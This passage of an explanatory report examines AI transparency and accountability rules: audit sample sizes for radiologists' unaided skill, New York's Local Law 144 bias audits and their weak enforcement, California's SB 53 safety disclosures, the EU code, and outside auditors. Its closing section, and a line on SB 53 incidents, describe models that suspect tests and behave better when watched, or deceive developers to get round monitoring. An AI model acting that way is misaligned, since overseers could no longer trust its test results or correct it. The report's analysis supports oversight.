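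MASAI offers another clue about whether using AI weakens radiologists' unaided reading. Before each session, the radiologists rolled a die to decide whether to read scans with or without AI, so the same people worked both ways for 20 months. If using AI had weakened their unaided reading, they should have found fewer cancers than usual in the comparison group, whose scans they read without it. They found 5.0 per 1,000, close to the programme's rate of about 5 per 1,000 before the trial.

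Sánchez proposes that clinics regularly audit how well their staff work without AI, but notes that nobody knows how often they should do this or how small a decline they could detect. A standard formula gives an idea of the difficulty. To have an 80% chance of detecting a change in a rate from *p*₁ to *p*₂, an auditor needs about this many cases from each period:

*n* = 7.84 × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

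For a drop like the Polish one, *n* is about 820 colonoscopies. A large clinic could manage that, but the Polish doctors averaged only 76 unaided colonoscopies each across both periods. Breast cancer is much rarer, so an auditor would need about 70,000 scans from each period to detect a fall from 5 to 4 cancers per 1,000 scans. A radiologist who reads 5,000 scans a year would take 14 years to read that many.

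Routine records will therefore rarely show that an individual radiologist is getting worse. A hospital would learn more by testing radiologists on old scans in which cancers are common and the outcomes are known, although they may read more carefully when they know it is a test. If each radiologist read the scans with and without AI, as the British readers did, the hospital could check both their unaided skill and how well they resist the AI's mistakes.

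## Bias audits and safety reports published for expert readers

Outsiders can rarely test a company's AI system, so some laws make companies publish bias audits or safety reports. Most members of the public won't read these documents and don't need to. One expert who finds a serious fault could protect millions of people, as long as someone can then make the company fix it.

New York City's Local Law 144 has required bias audits of automated hiring tools since July 2023. California's SB 53 has required developers of the most capable AI models to publish safety documents since January 2026.

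*The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (Shen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes three gaps that can make laws on training data disclosure fail. A specification gap exists when the required information cannot achieve the law's aim. For example, a writer cannot learn from a general summary of training data whether the developer used her book. An enforcement gap exists when nobody makes sure that companies disclose accurately, and an outcome gap exists when accurate disclosures don't change what companies do. Bias audits and safety reports can have the same gaps.

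### What the bias audits measure

An employer covered by Local Law 144 must hire an independent auditor every year, post a summary of the results on its website, and tell applicants that it will use the tool, as DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) explains. For tools that select candidates, the auditor works out what share of each sex and racial group the tool selects, then compares each group with the most selected one:

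impact ratio = group's selection rate / highest group's selection rate

If a tool selects 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women, the ratio for women is 0.40/0.50, or 0.8. American regulators generally treat a ratio below 0.8 as a sign of possible discrimination. But Local Law 144 sets no minimum, so an employer could publish a ratio of 0.3 and keep using the tool unless another law stopped it.

For *Auditing the Audits*, Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) collected every audit they could find up to November 2024. This took hundreds of hours, partly because the city keeps no central collection and some employers had replaced old audits with new ones at the same web address. Of the 116 audits, 83% were missing data on the race or sex of some applicants.

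Missing data can change the result considerably. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a tool selects 50 of 100 men and 45 of 100 women, for a ratio of 0.9. Another 50 applicants did not state their sex. If all of them were women, the true ratio depends on how many the tool selected:

None selected: (45 / 150) / 0.50 = 0.60

All selected: (95 / 150) / 0.50 ≈ 1.27

Gerchick and colleagues did this calculation for the audits that disclosed how many applicants were missing, and found that 70% of the ratios could have been below 0.8. They acknowledge that the missing applicants are unlikely to all come from one group. When they assumed that the missing applicants had the same mix of races and sexes as the others, the share fell to 28%.

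Some audits would reveal little even with complete data. Employers may pool their results with those of other companies that use the same tool, so an employer's audit might include few or none of its own applicants. Auditors may also use test data when there are too few real applicants, and at least one audit relied on scores from a random number generator. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (Cen and Alur, 2024) points out that the city left auditors to decide how to get access to a tool, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it. Even an expert reader can't make up for this lack of specification, because the published audit doesn't contain the necessary information.

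### How employers decide whether the law covers them

In autumn 2023, 155 Cornell University students searched for bias audits from 391 employers as if they were applying for jobs, spending up to 30 minutes on each search. *Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024) reports that 18 employers (5%) had posted an audit and 13 (3%) had posted a notice to applicants. Eleven had posted both.

The students may have missed some notices, since employers can send notices to people after they apply. But 5% may be too high for employers in general, because the researchers drew their sample from a list to which they had added companies already known to have posted audits.

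The other 373 employers did not necessarily break the law, which covers only tools that "substantially assist or replace" human judgment. Under the city's rules, a tool does this if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule a conclusion based on other evidence.

Two employers could therefore buy the same software and have different duties. If one bases 40% of its decision on the software's score and at most 30% on any other single factor, it needs an audit. If the other gives 40% to the score and 40% to an interview, it doesn't need one. An outsider cannot see these weights, and an employer can change them.

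Wright and colleagues call it "null compliance" when nobody outside a company can tell whether a missing audit is a violation. The employer might not use the kind of tool that must be audited, might have decided that the law doesn't cover it, or might be ignoring the law. Of the 26 employers that answered the researchers' questions, 23 said the law did not apply to them.

A researcher quoted by the accountants' society NYSSCPA (2024) said that employers have "almost unlimited discretion" over this question. The city's first draft would have covered most automated hiring tools. An auditor also quoted by NYSSCPA said that, under the final version, many employers argue they are exempt because their tool doesn't entirely replace human decision-making. This misreads the rules, which also cover tools that only assist people. It also assumes the person involved is an effective check, but participants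 in the American hiring experiment usually followed even a severely biased AI.

Employers have good financial reasons to decide they are exempt. A low impact ratio on a company's website could help an applicant sue for discrimination. The fine for not posting an audit is at most $1,500 a day, or $547,500 a year, and a lawsuit could cost far more. Several auditors told another group of researchers that clients had paid for audits of tools covered by the law and then decided not to post the audits.

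This may be why the posted audits looked so good at first. Only nine of the 386 ratios that Wright and colleagues examined were below 0.8, although auditors said that many tools on the market, perhaps most, would fall below that level. In the larger collection, Gerchick and colleagues found at least one ratio below 0.8 in 53% of audits. Both results can be true because a single audit can contain dozens of ratios.

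### Experts without power and a regulator without expertise

The audits were meant for job applicants too, but the Cornell students often clicked through 17 or more pages without finding an audit or notice. None of the audits they did find explained its results well enough to help someone decide whether to apply. An applicant can ask for a different selection process, but the employer usually doesn't have to offer one.

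Expert researchers at Cornell and the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) did read the audits, but they couldn't order an employer to change anything. That power belonged to the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection. Its commissioner at the time told the city council that the department was "not a subject matter expert in artificial intelligence or discrimination issues" (Mayuga, 2025, *Testimony of Commissioner Vilda Vera Mayuga*). The administration that passed the law had given the department no new resources to develop that expertise.

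In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, called the department's enforcement "ineffective". The department had reviewed the published audits of 32 companies and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 potential problems. They also found that the department had not used its own enforcement workbook or asked the city's technology office for help with these reviews.

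Timko and Schmidt explain in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that the department took the 32 companies from lists published by Cornell and the ACLU. The potential problems included auditors who might not have been independent and flaws in the data or methods. So the published audits contained useful evidence, and outside experts had shown the department where to look. But a review of companies that have posted an audit cannot identify companies that should have posted one and didn't.

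The department relied mainly on complaints to find such companies. It received two in two years, according to RiskTemplate's *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026), a vendor's blog post. When the Comptroller's staff made 12 test calls to the city's helpline, only three reached the department. Timko and Schmidt report that one caller was told to complain to the employer. A better helpline might not produce many more complaints, because rejected applicants cannot know how much weight the employer gave a score.

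The department accepted ten of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It refused to look for violations beyond those that people complain about, or to fully investigate the potential problems the Comptroller had found. It said there was no evidence of widespread non-compliance, which is weak reassurance because employers' discretion makes such evidence very hard to obtain. Timko and Schmidt's firm conducts these bias audits and would benefit from stricter enforcement, but their account of the findings agrees with DLA Piper's.

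WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026) reports that the department has since gained more money and staff, a new research and analytics division, and a new commissioner with a record of aggressive enforcement at the Federal Trade Commission. The law firm advises companies to list their automated hiring tools now. A more expert regulator could narrow the enforcement gap, but employers could still change how they use a tool so that the law doesn't cover it.

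Nobody knows whether the law has reduced discrimination, but it has led some employers to avoid the tools altogether, according to Columbia News Service's *City's Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* (2024). One employer told Wright and colleagues that it no longer used the tools for jobs in New York. Applicants benefit only if the recruiters who replace the tools are less biased, and the law doesn't require anyone to audit recruiters.

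### What California's developers must disclose

SB 53 addresses catastrophic risk, which it defines as the risk that an AI model will contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in damage. In that incident, the model must help with weapons such as biological ones, carry out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escape its developer's or user's control. According to AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), the law covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations. Its main duties apply to developers of such models whose annual revenue is above $500 million.

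| What a large developer must provide | Who receives it | What can follow |
|---|---|---|
| A framework explaining how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risks | The public | The state Attorney General can sue if the developer does not follow it |
| A report on each new model, summarising its risk assessments, their results and the role of outside evaluators | The public | The Attorney General can sue if the report is missing or misleading |
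| A summary of the catastrophic risks from its own internal use of its models, normally every three months | California's Office of Emergency Services, in confidence | The law gives the office no power to stop that use |
| A report of any critical safety incident, normally within 15 days | The Office of Emergency Services, in confidence | The office can pass it to the governor, legislators or the federal government |

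A court can impose a penalty of up to $1 million per violation, which is less than one day's revenue for even the smallest company with these duties. Only the Attorney General can sue for the penalty, so a victim or a watchdog group has to persuade the Attorney General to sue. The law doesn't require the Office of Emergency Services to employ anyone who can judge an AI risk assessment.

Stanford Law School's *California’s Disclosure Gambit* criticizes SB 53 for requiring developers to describe their precautions but not to prove that they work. The California law prescribes no tests and doesn't stop a developer from releasing a model that fails the developer's own tests. An earlier California bill would have banned the release of models that failed defined safety tests, but the governor vetoed it.

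This criticism leaves out the duty of large developers to comply with their own frameworks. If a company promises in its framework not to release a model that fails a certain test, releasing that model breaks the law. But the company decides what to promise, and it can weaken the framework later as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. A lawyer advising the company would probably recommend vague promises, which are harder to break.

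SB 53 has a specification gap too, because its definition of a critical safety incident leaves out many early warnings. If thieves copied a model's weights (the numbers that determine how it works), the developer would normally have to report the theft only if it led to death or injury. A model that deceives its developer to get around monitoring can count even if nobody is hurt, but only if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows that the risk of a catastrophe has materially increased. Developers can therefore comply fully without telling the state about many near misses.

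### The first year of SB 53

The first public dispute came within six weeks. In February 2026, Fortune (2026) reported that the Midas Project, a watchdog group, had accused OpenAI of breaking the law when it released GPT-5.3-Codex. The dispute was over whether the model could act independently enough to need extra safeguards. The group said OpenAI could not prove that the model lacked this ability, since an earlier, weaker model already led the world on tests of working without help. It added that if the rules were unclear, OpenAI should have clarified them before the release. OpenAI disputed the accusation.

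The Midas Project, an informed outsider, compared OpenAI's actions with its published promises, as the law intends. But the group could not sue OpenAI or demand its internal test results. The Attorney General's office told Fortune that it was committed to enforcing state law.

In September 2026, California Attorney General Rob Bonta opened an investigation into OpenAI over a breach at Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models, according to Shopifreaks' *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026), which summarises a POLITICO report. The investigation isn't yet evidence that SB 53 works, because Bonta already had a binding agreement with OpenAI, signed when the company restructured, that requires an internal committee to review each model's safety and security. He also said he was watching whether AI companies comply with state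 laws on consumer protection, competition, data security, privacy and civil rights.

The public can't yet see how many incidents developers have reported, because the reports are exempt from California's public records law. From 1 January 2027, the Office of Emergency Services must publish an annual summary that doesn't identify the companies, so readers will learn how common incidents are but not which developer to avoid.

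### Named responsibilities and outside auditors

The EU's 2025 code of practice for general-purpose AI covers how a company is run in more detail than SB 53 does. Developers that sign its safety chapter agree to make particular parts of the company responsible for overseeing, managing, monitoring and checking severe risks, and to give the people in charge of this work enough staff, information and computing power. SB 53 requires developers to describe their internal governance but lets them decide who is responsible for what.

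Under the code, developers send their detailed safety reports to the EU's AI Office, which since August 2026 has been able to demand more information, require a developer to restrict a model, and impose fines. If the office has enough specialists, this combines expertise and power better than either American law does. The code is also somewhat closer to a competence duty, because it makes people who can change the system responsible for understanding its risks. But the code is voluntary and doesn't require those people to pass a test.

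In the United States, six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) have agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December 2026, Reuters reported that month. An auditor inside the company could question staff and examine records that readers of a public report will not see. But the agreement is voluntary, and the minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are not due until 31 January 2027, so the auditors may have to start without them.

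Auditors under Local Law 144 were formally independent, but they often depended on data that the software vendor controlled, and no audit result counted as a failure. A company that chooses and pays its auditor can also replace one who is too strict. Wright and colleagues cite research on air pollution that found false or fabricated data from both regulated firms and outside auditors. An audit of an AI developer would be more trustworthy if a regulator chose the auditor and received the full results directly.

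### Why published commitments can still be useful

A written safety framework lets employees report that their company broke a promise, rather than only that a decision seemed reckless. SB 53 protects employees responsible for assessing or managing critical safety risks if they tell the Attorney General that their company has broken the law or created a specific and substantial catastrophic danger. These employees understand the technology and know what the company has left out of its reports.

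Disclosure may also change what a developer does before anyone reads the report, as it did with some restaurant owners. A company that must summarise its risk assessments has to carry some out, and it can be penalised for a false summary.

Published documents can also help lawmakers write better rules. Because some employers posted their audits, Gerchick and colleagues could identify what was missing and recommend a central collection, a standard format and a ban on overwriting old results. None of these changes would require applicants to understand an impact ratio. A central collection would also show the regulator which companies had stopped publishing.

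Other governments are already using SB 53 as a model or passing similar laws. Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* reports that California's governor presented it as a blueprint for other states. New York's RAISE Act will impose safety and reporting duties on large developers from January 2027, according to GLACIS, a vendor. But the spread of these laws doesn't show that they work. Many places copied Los Angeles's restaurant grades before anyone had re-examined their supposed health benefit. California's first incident summary will come too late to influence the first version of New York's law.

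### Models that suspect a test

Even an expert with the power to act can learn from a safety report only what the developer's tests revealed. The UK AI Security Institute reported in December 2026 that, in 96% of cases, an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in a test of its alignment, meaning whether it behaves as its developers intend. If a model behaves better when it suspects a test, its results will make it look safer than it is.

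A model may suspect that it is being tested without behaving differently. But if a report says only that the model passed, readers can't tell whether it is safe in general or only when it suspects a test. SB 53 requires developers to summarise the results of their assessments, but not specifically to disclose how often the model suspected it was being tested. An outside auditor could ask for that figure and check the test results against records of what the model did during ordinary work inside the company.
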